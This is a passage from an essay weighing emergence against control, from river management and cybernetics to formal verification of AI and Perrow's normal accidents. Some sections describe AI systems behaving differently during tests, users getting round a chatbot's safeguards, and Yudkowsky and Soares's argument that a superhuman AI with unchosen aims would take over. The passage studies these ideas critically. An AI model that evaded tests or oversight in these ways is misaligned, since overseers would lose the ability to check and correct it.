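The other difficulty is that Kauffman treats the adjacent possible as part of reality, not just as a way to talk about what people don't know. Something must then determine what belongs to it, or it would include everything imaginable, which he presumably doesn't want. He can't appeal to fixed laws of nature, because he says that life unfolds independently of them, or to human intuition, because he says that people cannot foresee the possibilities. Van der Merwe concludes that the theory is incomplete and inconsistent. This is a serious problem for Kauffman's claim of strong emergence, but it does little harm to his advice. A manufacturer can't list every future use of a product, whether the reason is metaphysical or just the size and variety of the world.

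### Hayles and the person in charge

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles questions whether the person meant to be in control exists. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she argues against the picture of a human being as a self-contained mind that chooses its aims and imposes them on the world. She thinks that conscious choice never had this kind of control, and that people tell themselves a story of mastery to explain results that came from processes they did not direct.

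In the book's conclusion, Hayles describes an alternative in which "emergence replaces teleology". Teleology is the idea that things move towards a purpose or a known end. This is the first in a list of replacements. In the last, a partnership between people and intelligent machines replaces the supposed destiny of human beings to dominate nature. She cautions that the "posthuman", her name for the new view of what people are, will not necessarily mean this, and can do so only if people pick out certain strands of it and combine them.

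She supports the idea of partnership with Edwin Hutchins's study of how crews navigate large ships. When the steering system failed on a navy vessel, the navigators had to calculate its position with charts and pocket calculators. They adapted to the emergency without designing a new procedure, and Hutchins reports that the organisation as a whole found the solution before any of its members did. This is a good example of emergence, but it doesn't show that emergence can replace purpose. Although the crew had not planned their method, they all knew it was supposed to tell them where the ship was.

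Hayles also uses Hutchins's work to answer Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who argued that people must never hand over judgement to computers, however well the programs work, because they would be giving up their responsibility. She replies that he assumes the self-contained mind she has rejected, and that people and their equipment have been making decisions jointly for thousands of years. She is probably right about how people reach decisions, but Weizenbaum was also worried about who is responsible for them. In navies, the captain is responsible for the ship, however many people and instruments helped to work out the course. One can therefore accept that thinking is spread over a whole system without accepting that responsibility is.

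### Pickering's rivers

Andrew Pickering, a former physicist who studies how scientists work, has made the most practical case for giving up control. He gives it at length in his book *Acting with the World* (2025). A shorter account, *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene* (Pickering, 2025), begins with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who saw nature as a tangle of feedback loops. People know some tricks that work on parts of the tangle, but these also affect other parts. The pesticide DDT, for example, killed songbirds as well as the insects it was meant to kill.

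Pickering borrows two words from Heidegger for two ways of dealing with such a world. "Enframing" means imposing a plan on nature and treating it as a stock of resources. "Poiesis" means acting with nature, by finding out what it tends to do and adapting to it. Poiesis involves what he calls a "dance of agency", in which people do something, see how the world responds, and change what they do next.

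Pickering accepts that control sometimes works. In a 2023 essay, he describes physicists who were looking for free quarks, particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. They floated tiny grains of graphite, and later small steel cylinders, in a magnetic field and measured how these samples moved in an electric field between two metal plates. The samples repeatedly behaved in ways that the physicists' theory of their equipment did not predict. At one stage the physicists got credible results by moving the plates further apart, although in theory the plates should have been as close together as possible. By tinkering in this way, they eventually built equipment reliable enough for them to publish their findings. Pickering calls such dependable arrangements "islands of stability". They are rare and hard to find, and they can always break down, but both science and everyday life are built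 on them.

Pickering's main examples of giving up control are rivers. The US Army Corps of Engineers has tried for more than a century to hold the Mississippi in place with levees, which are raised banks, and other structures. Pickering reports that confining the river seems to have made its floods worse. He prefers diversions, openings in the levees that let the river carry sediment to places where land has been lost to the sea. He describes this as letting go, although engineers choose where to put the openings and can fit them with gates. Louisiana began building a large gated diversion into Barataria Bay in 2023 and cancelled it in 2025, after the cost had reached about three billion dollars and oyster and shrimp fishers had protested that the fresh water would ruin their catch.

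In the Netherlands, a programme called Room for the River moved or partly removed dykes along the Rhine so that the land could absorb floods. Some farmers now live on raised mounds and use the low ground around them when it is dry. Engineers gave the river more space at more than 30 places, but they still calculated how much it needed to meet their target. The target was for the Rhine to carry 16,000 cubic metres of water a second safely past the German border instead of 15,000.

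Pickering also mentions a Dutch case in which people came closer to actually giving up control. At the Oostvaardersplassen, a nature reserve on land reclaimed from the sea, managers left herds of cattle, horses and deer to find their own food and let their numbers rise and fall naturally. In the winter of 2017–18 more than 3,000 of the animals died. Rangers shot most of them because the animals were going to starve. After public protests, the province put limits on the herds.

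The best measurements come from the Colorado River. Since engineers completed the Glen Canyon Dam in 1963, the Grand Canyon downstream has received less than 5 per cent of the sand it used to get, according to *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management* (Topping, Grams and colleagues, 2026). The river's sandbars, which provide beaches and shelter for fish, began to wash away. *Sandbar deposition caused by high-flow experiments on the Colorado River* (Grams, 2019) adds that the dam makes large floods rarer, so the river has fewer chances to build the bars up, and raises flows during the rest of the year. These higher flows, which rise and fall daily with electricity production, wear the bars down faster.

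In 1983 the dam's operators had to release a great deal of water in an emergency, and the flood happened to rebuild some sandbanks temporarily. Operators later began to stage floods on purpose, measure the effects and adjust the next flood. The new sandbanks kept eroding, so the operators started waiting until storms had washed fresh sand into the Colorado from two tributaries below the dam. Most of the floods therefore come in October or November, after the summer rains, as Grand Canyon Trust's *How Grand Canyon High-flow Experiments Work* explains. The floods do not change the total amount of water released each year, because operators release less in the following months.

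The US Geological Survey (USGS) measured the bars for 31 years. They shrank overall between 1990 and 2003, when there was only one controlled flood larger than the power plant's normal capacity. Floods then became more frequent, and by 2020 some 61 per cent of the sites held more sand than they had in 1990. But the preliminary figures of Topping and colleagues show that the improvement depended on continued effort:

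| | 2012–2016 | 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Times that conditions called for a flood | 5 | 5 |
| Floods that followed | 4 | 2 |
| Effect on sandbars | Floods generally added more than erosion removed | Erosion generally removed more than floods added |

Floods still enlarged the bars at about 60 per cent of sites and caused a net loss at only about 10 per cent. The supply of sand was growing in three of the river's five stretches, so some of the material for new bars was going unused. The two periods may have differed in other ways, such as the size of ordinary releases, so the table alone can't prove that the missing floods account for the whole difference. Even so, Pickering's statement that the programme has succeeded in restoring the ecosystem is too generous, because many of the sandbars are maintained only as long as operators keep staging floods.

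The operators still exercise control, through regulation. They open the gates of a dam when they choose, for an aim they can state, then measure the result and correct what they do. They gave up the hope that the dam's design would settle everything in advance.

Pickering could accept most of this description, since he calls the dance of agency a feedback loop and regards a thermostat as a regular version of it. He objects only to one-way command. He might add that the operators did more than a thermostat can, because they changed their method as they learned. He compares them to a machine by the cybernetician Ross Ashby that rewired itself until it reached a balance. But that makes "acting with" nature a flexible kind of regulation, so he is wrong to present it as the opposite of control. He also says that poiesis mostly does without science and treats the Colorado as an exception. Yet the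 Colorado is the case with the clearest evidence of success, and without the measurements nobody would know that the bars had started to shrink again.

### Who gains, and who answers for harm

Kelly extended his argument from beehives to markets. In *Kevin Kelly's Complexity Theory* (1999), Best and Kellner object mainly that the people who run an economy, unlike a river, have interests to hide. They call Kelly's claim that "No one is in control" a mystification, because particular companies and individuals plainly have a great deal of power. Large firms take over their rivals, and governments step in during a crisis. Calling the result self-organised makes it look like a fact of nature, and citizens may conclude that they should leave it alone. Best and Kellner also point out that Kelly wants workers to organise themselves from below but still expects managers to lead them.

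Self-organisation need not produce anything good, even when nobody is manipulating it. Bactra Review's *The Self-Organizing Economy* quotes the economist Paul Krugman's example of a city whose racially mixed neighbourhoods break up into large segregated ones. The city becomes more organised but not better. Praising self-organisation for its own sake therefore ignores whether the people who live with the result are better or worse off.

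Kelly has a partial defence, since he wrote that "whether we understand a system or not, we are responsible for it". Best and Kellner acknowledge that late in the book he asks for shared control rather than none, and they agree that giving up absolute control over natural and technical things can be sensible. They disagree with him about society, where the best reply to them is that central control also hides who gains and who loses. The planners of the Glen Canyon Dam delivered electricity to their customers while the canyon lost its beaches. Spreading control more widely can give a say to people the planners overlooked. Best and Kellner want something similar themselves, a "critical complexity theory" in which power from below means direct democracy.

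Both sides can favour decentralisation, but they disagree about whether it sustains itself. Kelly thought that systems in which information flows freely would inevitably lead to democracy. Best and Kellner think that people have to win democracy through political struggle, and the history of the Internet, Kelly's favourite example, supports them. The Internet still has no central command, but a handful of companies now run much of what people do on it.

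Kelly also doesn't say who "we" are in "we are responsible." Responsibility is clearer on the Colorado River. A 1992 law requires the government to operate the dam in a way that protects the Grand Canyon, an agreed rule sets the conditions for releasing a flood, and government scientists report how often the operators don't release one when those conditions are met. People set up these arrangements, and anyone who wants to know why the sandbars are shrinking can use them to find out whom to ask.

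## The case for keeping control

The operators of the Glen Canyon Dam can learn by trial and error, because if a sandbar washes away this year, they can rebuild it next year. The operators of a nuclear reactor have far less room for mistakes. People who want to keep complex technology under control therefore disagree about when control is needed. Some think nobody should run a hazardous system until its builders have specified what it may do and shown that it will stay within those limits. Others think people can regulate a system they don't fully understand, as long as they measure what it does and correct it quickly enough.

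### Showing safety before use

In several hazardous industries, a company needs a safety case before it may operate. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The burden of proof falls on the company, so an inspection that finds no faults isn't enough.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to hold powerful AI systems to a standard at least as high. Their approach has three components:

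- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. Other people can check the result.

For a lift, the specification might be that the doors never open between floors, and the world model would cover the motor, the brake and the sensors. The verifier would have to account for every situation the lift could get into, whereas a tester can only check the lift on a large number of rides.

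Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is inadequate because developers can fix only the failures they find. OpenAI had people test ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. An advanced system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Showing that failures are rare also takes a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help probably fails less than once per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of passing that test, and a tester who wants 95 per cent confidence needs about three million faultless miles. The result also stops being valid if other drivers start to behave differently around the car.

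Some advocates of control compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. The comparison supports the strict version of the argument less than it seems to, because engineers developed that theory partly by studying collapsed bridges, while people went on crossing others.

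The main weakness of the approach is that a proof covers only the world model, so it can't rule out harm through a route the model leaves out. Kauffman's point about uses that nobody can list applies here. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate what might happen where it can't be exact. Engineers can do this for a lift, but for a system that talks to millions of people, someone would have to define "harm" mathematically and work out how a paragraph of text might cause it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise.

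*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds a theoretical limit. Any sound proof system can handle only a fixed amount of information, and some cases contain more than that, however fast the computer. This weakens the case for control less than it seems to, because a regulator doesn't have to certify every safe system and can refuse those that nobody can prove safe. Some good systems would then stay switched off, and if nearly all large learned systems fall into this group, the loss would be very large.

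*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. Researchers verify smaller neural networks and compare their tools in an annual competition. But the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that a learned component with even a small chance of error is hard to fit into a proof about a larger system that also contains conventional software.

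The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put the strict version into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, which ARIA hoped would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency said it had dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for the task because general models were improving faster than it had expected. The programme's director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that £18 million has moved to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

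The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where formal verification has a good record. Programmers have proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. In a US military research project, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, including attacks on a helicopter that could carry a crew. Such proofs used to take so much labour that few people attempted them, but Ammann expects AI agents to greatly reduce that labour. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the same opportunity, for instance to prove that an AI agent can act only inside approved systems, but notes that verification can secure only part of what is vulnerable.

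The strict version has therefore retreated from proving how the AI will behave to proving limits on what it can do. This is sensible, because a proved limit on which files a program can change will hold whatever the program tries to do. But an agent with permission to send emails can still send a convincing lie. Ammann also points out that once machines write and check the proofs, people mostly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they still have to judge for themselves.

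### Correction without a forecast

Feedback, which Wiener put at the heart of cybernetics, asks for much less knowledge. Suppose that *x* is the number of degrees by which a vat of chemicals is too hot. If nobody does anything, the error grows by 20 per cent at every step. An operator measures it and applies a correction *u*, which is *k* times the error as it stood *d* steps ago:

```
x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)
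u(t)   = -k x(t-d)
```

With no delay, each step multiplies the error by 1.2 − *k*. The error dies out if this number is between −1 and 1, so any *k* between 0.2 and 2.2 works. With *k* = 0.7, an error of 10 degrees falls to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. The operator needs only a rough idea of how fast errors grow, because a correction of *k* = 1.2 works for any growth factor between 0.2 and 2.2. The operator doesn't need to know what heated the vat or when it will happen again.

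Delay changes this:

| Delay in steps | Values of *k* that work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 to about 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.2 to about 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 to about 0.27 |
| 5 or more | none |

With *k* = 0.7 again but a delay of two steps, the error grows from 10 to 14.4 degrees before the first correction arrives, and strong corrections keep coming after the vat has cooled. The vat ends up 19 degrees too cold, then 28 degrees too hot, and the swings keep growing. A gentler correction would have worked at this delay, but at a delay of five steps, any correction strong enough to stop the error growing is too strong to use with measurements that old. Engineers can still stabilise the vat with a more sophisticated controller that calculates the present temperature from old measurements, but this requires a good model of the vat, which they can do without when correction is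 quick.

Feedback also acts only after something has started to go wrong. The vat in the equations can recover from an error of any size, but a real vat might explode if it gets 13 degrees too hot. Feedback therefore works best against harm that builds gradually, can be measured and can be undone. The advocates of proof have the better case when a disaster would be sudden and irreversible.

Engineers can combine emergence and control by letting a complicated controller that nobody fully understands run a plant while a simple monitor checks it against a formally stated rule. If the controller is about to break the rule, a verified backup takes over. The proof that the plant will follow the rule then has to cover the monitor, the backup and the switch to the backup, but not the controller.

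### How many responses a regulator needs

A regulator that reacts quickly may still have too few ways to react. The psychiatrist and cybernetician Ross Ashby made this point precise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with his law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of different states something can be in, and the law holds that "only variety can destroy variety", meaning that a regulator needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces.

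Suppose that 1,000 distinct disturbances can hit a system, and its regulator has 10 responses. Suppose also that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Two disturbances can then end in the same outcome only if the regulator responds to them differently. At most 10 disturbances can therefore share an outcome, so there must be at least 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 outcomes. The regulator would need 1,000 responses to produce the same outcome every time. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby connected this law of requisite variety to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much error a correction channel can remove from a noisy message.

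Something simpler than an AI model may still be able to control it. The law seems to imply otherwise, but its assumption often fails. A thick wall keeps a cellar at much the same temperature in a thousand kinds of weather without responding to any of them. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopaedia article, gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. People can also reduce the disturbances, for instance by giving a machine fewer ways to act, or decide that all 100 outcomes are acceptable. The law requires something to absorb the variety, but that need not be the person in charge.

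Ashby had already built a regulator that had no model of its surroundings. *The Science of the Unknowable* (Pickering, 2006) describes this machine, the homeostat of 1948, which had to keep an electric current within limits while other homeostats wired to it disturbed the current. Whenever the current went out of bounds, a switch changed the machine's internal resistance to another of its 25 settings, in an order taken from a table of random numbers. It kept switching until the current stayed within bounds. By Ashby's law, it could control the current against disturbances from a machine with 25 settings but might fail against one with 50. The search also takes time, and the current stays out of bounds until it ends, which is harmless in a laboratory.

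The management consultant Stafford Beer wanted to run companies this way. He argued in 1959 that some systems, including the brain, the firm and the economy, are too complex for anyone ever to know completely, however much data they collected. Pickering admires Beer for accepting this, but Beer drew a practical conclusion about control from it. He thought a company should spend less effort on records of the past and more on reacting well to what happens next.

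By 1960 Beer had tried out part of a "cybernetic factory" at a steel rolling mill in Templeborough, in northern England. Every day, clerks turned figures on purchases, costs, cash and credit into 12 variables, six for the state of the mill and six for its economic surroundings. An artificial brain modelled on the homeostat was supposed to keep the two sets in balance. Beer thought designing such a brain would defeat the purpose, so he looked for one in nature. He fed iron filings to water fleas so he could influence them with magnets, and he later tried a whole pond in a tank. He never found a useful way to get information into and out of the creatures, and the mill's managers went on making the decisions.

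So the factory that actually ran relied on human judgement, aided by a better and faster summary of the facts. The same was true of Beer's best-known project, a network of telex machines that linked nationalised factories in Chile to the government in the early 1970s. Officials used it to redirect supplies during a strike by truck owners in 1972. These cases show that people can manage a system they can't fully know, but not that a machine could do it for them.

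### Does a good regulator need a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." The title comes close to saying that every regulator must contain a full model of what it regulates. If that were true, nobody could regulate a system without first understanding it, and the feedback version would lose its main attraction.

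Conant and Ashby proved a narrower result, which covers only the simplest good regulators. They counted a regulator as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and the simplest of these never vary their response needlessly. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that such regulators follow a fixed rule, which assigns one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby called this kind of regulator a model because its responses follow the system's states, much as a simplified map follows a coastline.

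Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, object that the word "every" in the original paper's title is wrong, because the theorem does not cover good regulators that are more complicated than they need to be. The original version also assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) points out, whereas real regulators have only what their sensors pick up. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes that the theorem is of little immediate use for neural networks, since its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice. The word "model" is also too strong, because a regulator that always gives the same response counts as a model if that response happens to suit every state.

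Virgo and colleagues offer a more general replacement for the original good regulator theorem. An observer first decides which states are good, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. An agent is a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, the agent and the room together never leave the good states. The observer can then always describe the agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently with new sensor readings. But these beliefs are part of the observer's description and may be trivial, so an engineer can't use the theorem to decide how much understanding to build in.

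The internal model principle, which control engineers proved in the 1970s, holds that a controller can cancel a whole class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. Suppose a faulty heater adds one degree to the vat at every step. With *k* = 0.7 and no delay, the temperature settles two degrees too high and stays there, because the correction depends on the error and would vanish if the error did. To remove this error, the controller has to keep a running total of past errors and correct for that too. The total ends up matching the heater's steady push, so it is a very small model of that push. Exact control therefore requires more knowledge than rough control, which requires little.

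### Steering a network from a few points

A maker who knows how to correct every part of a large system might still be unable to reach them all. In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) asked how many points in a network someone must control to steer the whole. They began from a belief Bacon would have recognised, that the ultimate proof of understanding a system is the ability to control it.

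The paper uses the strict definition from control theory, in which a system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. It also assumes that each node's state changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of the states of the nodes pointing to it, plus any outside input. The method selects the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Any node that no selected link points to is a "driver node" and needs its own input.

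In a chain of four nodes, A → B → C → D, all three links qualify, so a single input at A controls all four nodes. In a star, where a hub points to three outer nodes, only one link qualifies because they all start at the hub. The star needs three inputs because a signal sent through the hub reaches all the outer nodes together and can't set them independently.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to dozens of real networks, with results such as these:

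| Network | Share of nodes that need their own input |
|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger map) | 96.5% |
| Links between pages of a university website | 67.7% |
| Texas power grid | 32.5% |
| Nervous system of a nematode worm | 16.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing company | 1.3% |

The result depended mainly on how many links each node had. Sparse networks with very uneven connections were the hardest to control, and the driver nodes tended not to be the well-connected hubs.

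Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) soon objected, in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, that in this model a node that receives no signal never changes. Real nodes do change when left alone, since animals die and proteins break down. Mathematically, this tendency is a link from a node to itself, so including it gives every node a chosen link pointing to it. A single input signal, wired to enough nodes to reach all the others, can then control almost any network. Cowan and colleagues don't believe that one signal could steer a real food web. They conclude that the method addresses the wrong question, and that engineers should find out how close a system is to being uncontrollable.

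Biologists had a different complaint. Liu and colleagues had estimated that full control of a gene network requires controlling about 80 per cent of its nodes. In *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks* (2011), Müller and Schuppert pointed out that experimenters turn one type of cell into another by activating five or fewer of its roughly 30,000 genes. Liu and colleagues replied that reprogramming only moves a cell from one stable state to another, which is much easier than reaching every possible state. They added that maps of gene networks were very incomplete, and that with ten times as many links the estimate would fall to about 11 per cent. This is a large concession, because we can learn little about cells from an estimate that depends so much on the quality of the map.

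Assuming that effects add up also leads to errors. In *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, Jiang and Lai (2019) studied ecological networks and a gene network that had collapsed past a tipping point. The well-connected nodes were best able to revive them, the reverse of what the simpler linear theory implies. As Gates and Rocha (2016) put it in their title, *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*.

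The dispute supports the feedback version, because people seldom need to be able to put a system into any possible state. A doctor wants to turn a diseased cell into a healthy one and doesn't need to be able to produce every state in between. Later work pursues this narrower aim. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016) presents a method for steering a network towards patterns it can settle into on its own. *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (2022) makes large nonlinear networks manageable by exploiting how many effects stay local.

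### Engineering that uses emergence

If a system has stable patterns of its own, engineers can try to use them. In *Engineering complex systems*, the engineer Julio Ottino (2004) made much the same distinction as Kelly did between clocks and swarms. He called a luxury watch complicated, and the Internet and the US power grid complex, because engineers designed the two networks' components but nobody planned how they would all connect.

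Ottino saw a conflict between emergence and control, since "Engineering is not about letting systems be." But he thought engineers could guide systems that organise themselves, for example by setting the constraints within which the shape of a wing evolves on a computer. He also reported research suggesting that a system tuned for the best performance often runs a risk of complete ruin, and that its designers can remove this risk by giving up a little performance. This approach is useful to anyone who can't predict a system in detail, because it leaves room for surprises.

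Regulation can work in complex systems if the response comes soon enough. Health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s by quickly finding each outbreak, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them. David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, therefore draws too neat a contrast between mechanical and complex systems in *Emergent Engineering*. He asks how people could reach the moon and harness the atom but do so badly at stabilising economies and reducing disease. He blames the practice of applying mechanical design methods to complex systems, and wants new methods drawn from biology and social life.

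*The future of complexity engineering* (Frei and Di Marzo Serugendo, 2012) reviews attempts to build technology out of many interacting parts with little or no central control. One system that was built, the Swarm-bots, consists of small wheeled robots with grippers. When one breaks down, others carry it to a repair zone. If a whole cluster has failed, the working robots form a group as large as the job needs and coordinate with coloured lights. Nobody tells a particular robot which one to rescue, but the engineers decided how each robot would respond to its neighbours, and they judged the group by a purpose they had chosen. Frei and Di Marzo Serugendo also put the danger from such small robots at close to zero, so a failure would do little harm.

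They list controlling emergence as one of the field's open challenges, at least to the point where people can be sure "what systems will avoid doing". That again requires a safety case. In *Engineering Emergence*, Polack (2005) explained why such assurance is hard to give. Engineers normally build a system piece by piece and check each piece, but correct pieces don't guarantee that the right behaviour will emerge when they are put together. She was working on designs for artificial blood platelets, which would have to clump at a wound without blocking an artery. The safety case has to cover the parts, how they combine and the surroundings in which they do so.

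### A mathematical theory from 2026

In *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (November 2026), Li and Lu tried to combine emergence and control in one theory. A bifurcation is a point where a small change alters the set of states a system can settle into. Their main conclusion is that making a system more capable doesn't make it more controllable.

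They measure capability by a number *S* between 0 and 1, and assume that existing capability helps to produce more, according to a function *F*(*S*). They prove that if *F* starts at zero and its curve flattens as it rises, its initial slope Γ alone determines whether capability lasts. Capability dies away to zero if Γ is 1 or less, and otherwise settles at a single positive level. For *F*(*S*) = 1 − e^(−Γ*S*), capability falls to zero when Γ is 0.9 and settles at about 0.58 when Γ is 1.5.

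Li and Lu's proof needs one condition they don't state, because a curve can flatten and still stay above *S* forever, but their example satisfies it. The result is familiar from epidemiology, where the same equation gives the share of a population that an epidemic will reach if each case infects Γ others. Li and Lu have shown what follows if capability grows like this, but they haven't shown that it does in any AI model.

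The part about control is more original. They describe supervision as a stock of ability to tell different kinds of behaviour apart. It grows with investment and decays with staff turnover and changes to the system, and they assume that it decays faster once it no longer covers what the system does. Here is a case with invented numbers:

- The supervisors need 10 units of ability to cover the system's behaviour.
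- Supervision loses 10 per cent a year, or 20 per cent once it has fallen below 10 units.
- The organisation adds 1.5 units a year.

Supervision settles at 15 units if it starts above 10, and at 7.5 if it starts below 10. The same budget can therefore support working or failed supervision, depending on its starting level. Keeping supervision working takes just over 1 unit of investment a year, but rebuilding it after a failure takes more than 2.

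This would be an important warning if it were true of real organisations. The warning depends on the assumption of faster decay, which Li and Lu put into their equations. To support it they cite an experiment on language models, which is not evidence about supervisors. They also assume that the effort of supervision grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so that going from a thousand tasks to a million doubles it. But they report that measured audit costs grow faster than this. They hold supervisors' productivity constant too, which leaves open what happens if AI helps with the checking.

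The paper's main conclusion is plausible, but it is almost assumed from the start, because the paper gives capability and supervision separate equations with separate parameters. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet verified any of its claims on a real system, and it has few measurements of supervision apart from some figures on human reviewers. It uses "controllability" to mean the power to allow or forbid, so its theory is about oversight more than regulation.

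The best-supported part of the paper is a requirement from engineering practice that whatever can stop a system must be independent of it. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses after its makers replaced separate safety interlocks with software in the machine itself. Li and Lu also mention the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor.

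### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Verifiers, regulators and independent gates all add parts to a system. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems this can make matters worse, because safety devices create new ways for things to go wrong together. His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979:

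1. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped.
2. Backup pumps started automatically, but no water got through because someone had left valves closed after maintenance.
3. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape.
4. An indicator in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed that it had closed.
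5. The operators thought that there was too much water in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

None of these failures was remarkable alone. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were bound to happen sooner or later in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one event follows another quickly, with little slack for recovery.

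Complexity and tight coupling cause problems for both versions of control. A verifier using a world model in which a valve closes on command would have certified the same mistake that the operators made. In the feedback example, tight coupling makes the error grow faster, and complexity lengthens the delay because people first have to find out what is wrong. Perrow added that the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures because there is no time for discussion. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but keep and improve other technologies, such as aviation and chemical plants.

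A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. They observed air traffic control centres, a nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers. On the carriers they found both kinds of organisation that Perrow thought incompatible. Officers gave orders through the normal hierarchy at quiet times, but at busy times whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing. In a story that researchers often repeat, a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The crew sent the ship's aircraft to bases on land until they found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation.

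This is good evidence against Perrow's claim that no organisation can do both, but weaker evidence that other organisations could copy the result. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so it couldn't show that the habits it saw caused those records. Carrier crews are also well funded and constantly practise the same operations, whereas people who run a new technology have had little practice.

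The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses in an organisation that was supposed to be exceptionally reliable. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite came into view. Sagan concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth. But no accident with these weapons has ever caused a nuclear explosion, though the conventional explosives in some of them have gone off. Perrow also never said how often normal accidents should happen, so a defender of reliable organisations can read the same history as a success.

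In 2004, Karen Marais, Nicolas Dulac and Nancy Leveson, who study system safety, criticised both sides. They argued that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers avoided the properties Perrow warned about. The designers divided the sky into sectors with few interactions between them, and the rules keep aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to notice and correct mistakes. In exchange, the airspace carries fewer flights than it could.

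## How much of a large AI model do its makers decide?

The designers of airspace drew the boundaries between sectors themselves, but a training program sets the billions of internal numbers, called weights, in a large language model. People disagree about whether the makers designed the model or only started the process that produced it.

### The claim that AI models are "grown"

In a speech at the Vatican in May 2026, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contrasted AI models with aeroplanes. Anthropic published the text as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026). Olah said that engineers understand an aeroplane because they designed every part of it and know the physics that acts on it. AI models, he said, "are grown" on a structure roughly modelled on the brain and on a huge inheritance of human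 writing, and they remain partly mysterious even to the people who train them. The idea was already familiar when he spoke. Kelly wrote about growing complex systems in the 1990s, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* uses "grown, not built" as a stock description.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares drew the most drastic conclusion from it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly like this:

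1. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, but not the weights it produces.
2. The procedure favours certain behaviour during training. Many different internal aims would lead to that behaviour, so the makers can't choose which aim the model ends up with.
3. An AI far more capable than people, with an aim that nobody chose, would take the resources people need to live, and they would be unable to stop it.
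4. People would not get a second try.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build such an AI with anything like current methods, and they want an international ban. They compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants. Evolution gave those ancestors a taste for sugar, and their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

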